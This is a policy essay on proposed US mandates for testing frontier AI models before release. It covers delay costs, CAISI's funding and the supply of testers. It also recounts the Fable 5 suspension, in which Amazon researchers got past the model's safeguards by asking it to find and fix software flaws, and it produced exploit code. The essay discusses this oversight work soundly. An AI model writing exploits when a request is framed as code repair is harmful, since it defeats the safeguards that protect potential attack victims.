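Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a developer recovers a significant part of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A developer that delays release by a week therefore loses one of the model's most profitable weeks. Ball is a former White House AI adviser and co-author of the proposal to regulate companies instead of models. He wrote the piece in June 2026, shortly before he was due to join OpenAI, and says the views are his own.

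Ball doesn't put a figure on this. Suppose a model earns $50 million a week above its running costs for 26 weeks, until a rival releases something better. That comes to $1.3 billion. If the developer waited the full 30 days that the voluntary federal review allows, it would lose

30 ÷ 7 × $50 million ≈ $214 million

or about a sixth of the total, and nearly 800 times what the ten testers cost. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, so the loss would be about a fifth of a training budget of that size.

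But the loss is this large only if the rival launches on its original date. If the law makes the rival wait 30 days too, the profitable period starts a month late and also ends a month late. The developer then loses mainly the interest on its income, which at 10% a year is

$1.3 billion × 0.10 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $11 million

A delay that applies to every company harms each one much less than the same delay applied to it alone. The actual harm would probably be somewhere in between, because some foreign rivals would not have to wait.

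Developers can also have a model tested while they finish preparing it for release. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations all tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Developers lose few sales when testing fits into the existing schedule, but they lose the whole month's sales if it can start only when everything else is ready. Legislators could avoid much of this expense by letting testers start on a nearly finished model and then briefly check the final version.

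Ball also argues against delay because developers need large-scale public use to learn which safeguards work, and because companies are building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. The second reason is a good argument against restricting a model to a hundred or so approved companies, which he feared was becoming government policy, but a much weaker one against a one-month test.

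### CAISI's budget

IFP put CAISI's fiscal 2026 operating budget at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan from a government technology fund. By November, the center's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, which may explain the lower figure.

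The lowest proposal for a larger budget is $20 million a year, in a bill described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The highest is $155 million, the upper estimate in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

| Proposal | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| House committee's bill, for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
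| IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI | $26 million |
| The President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | $84 million |
| Rep. Obernolte's amendment to the House bill | $100 million |
| FAS's enlarged center | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |

Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Sexton, who wants compulsory vetting before release, asks for at least $100 million. Passing the bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would have to appropriate it separately. In November, Congress had still not settled spending for 2027, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations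 Bills* notes that the current stopgap expires on 11 December.

At IFP's rate, $10 million pays for 28 technical employees and leaves almost nothing for computing. If they formed two teams that each needed a month per model, CAISI could test 24 models a year. If developers submitted 30, six would still be waiting at the end of the year, and the last two would not get their results for another three months. In the example above, a three-month delay would cost each of their developers about $650 million. Developers therefore have good reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI.

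More money would not solve all of the center's problems. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, CAISI hired and lost a director within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this arrangement will bring the center more influence and money. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress its findings, which would matter more if the law required them.

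### The supply of outside testers

There is no reliable count of people qualified to test frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology says that a pool of qualified outside auditors does not meaningfully exist yet. Ball is more optimistic and lists six organisations from which such a pool could grow: the Frontier Model Forum, AVERI, METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. But only METR and Apollo are known mainly for testing models. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and Fathom mostly promotes policy.

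Ball thinks private assessors could hire better people than a government agency, because they can pay more, buy computing power quickly and offer a more flexible workplace. He also expects other countries to trust a private body more than a US government agency. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials. With only about five frontier developers, it might be faster for the government to do the assessments itself, and officials would not depend on a developer's fees. Government and private assessors would recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom work for the developers. Higher pay can move these people between employers, but it will take years to train many more.

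A qualified tester also needs several things that money alone does not provide:

- access to the model both with its safeguards and without them
- enough time before release, or before wide internal use
- security clearance and classified computers for some work on weapons and cyberattacks
- legal protection, since a developer's terms of use may forbid the attacks that testers have to try.

Government testers have an advantage in getting classified information. Sexton expects private assessors to find it harder to obtain, though the Institute for Security and Technology points out that even CAISI lacks settled arrangements for receiving it from other agencies. A statute could, at little expense, give legal protection to approved testers who act in good faith and contain their experiments.

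In June 2026 Anthropic promised government testers early access to important new models, help from its technical staff and significant computing power. This would relieve some of the shortage, but CAISI would depend on a company it was testing. Congress could instead pay for the computing power, or collect the money from all covered developers so that no single company could withdraw it.

### Whether testing duties protect large companies

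Opponents of mandates often argue that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and small ones cannot. Supporters usually reply that the duties cover only a handful of very rich developers. They are right that these developers can afford the testing fees. A $5 million test is 0.05% of the $10 billion that a developer must have spent to fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and 0.5% of a $1 billion budget.

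Delay is a bigger problem for a new competitor. A large developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a start-up with one product and six months of cash may have nothing else to sell. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the duty to test to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier tier. A fair queue and a fixed time limit would help such a company more than a discount on the fee. A fixed compute threshold would also cover smaller companies as training became cheaper.

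Large companies could gain a more lasting advantage by writing the standards. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers. The institute warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. Leaving testing voluntary does not protect small companies either, if officials restrict new models to a few trusted customers. Ball worries that such restrictions would concentrate power among organisations that already have a lot of it.

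### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

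On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable or Mythos. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Earlier export controls had mostly covered chips and computing equipment, according to Inquirer's *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*.

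The letter did not explain the danger in detail. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no new capability.

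Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 19 days offline.

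*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security problems and fix them, to tell officials about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. None of these commitments specifies what another developer's model would have to do to stay on the market.

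People wary of government control see the case as a warning about what officials do once they can stop a release. Ball thinks the 2 June order on supposedly voluntary testing had already created a licensing system in practice, with requirements that nobody knew, including the officials in charge. Anthropic argued that a government policy of recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Supporters of mandates draw the opposite lesson. Sexton blames the lack of an agreed procedure, and notes that the officials who received Amazon's warning had not taken part in the earlier safety tests.

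Sexton's reading fits the facts better, because the government used a power it already had, which rejecting a testing law would not have removed. Ball and Anthropic also support some regulation. Ball wants government-licensed auditors, and Anthropic said in its statement that it supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

But a duty to test before release would not have prevented the suspension. Fable 5 had already had thousands of hours of testing, and it was a report received by the government after launch that led to the suspension. A useful law would also have to specify who judges such a report, how serious the problem must be and how long the developer has to fix it. Even a clear procedure could be slow, since a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline.

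Anthropic is drafting a scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. Officials could use such a scale, but they should set the level that triggers a suspension themselves, because the companies drafting the scale would be subject to it.

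### Weights that nobody can recall

The government could suspend Fable 5, and Anthropic could repair it, because customers used the model through services that Anthropic could switch off. Neither is possible once people have downloaded a model's weights, so testing before release matters more for models released that way.

Suppose a flaw allows $1 million of damage a day. If the developer controls the model and fixes the flaw in 20 days, the damage is $20 million. If people keep using flawed downloaded copies for two years, the damage is $730 million. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so reporting duties also work less well for downloaded copies.

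A university or small company that gives its model's weights away may have no income to pay for the test, so public funding makes more sense for such a model than for a commercial one. The developer could also offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights only after a deep test. Researchers would get some early access, and the developer could still withdraw the model if testers found something serious.

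An American testing duty would have less effect on foreign developers. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic says could reproduce Fable 5's exploit, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. If American developers had to wait while similar foreign models remained available to download, they would lose customers and the law would prevent little harm. The law would do more good if it applied to a model clearly more dangerous than anything already available. CAISI can test foreign models without their developers' help once the weights are public, but by then it can only warn people and help them prepare.
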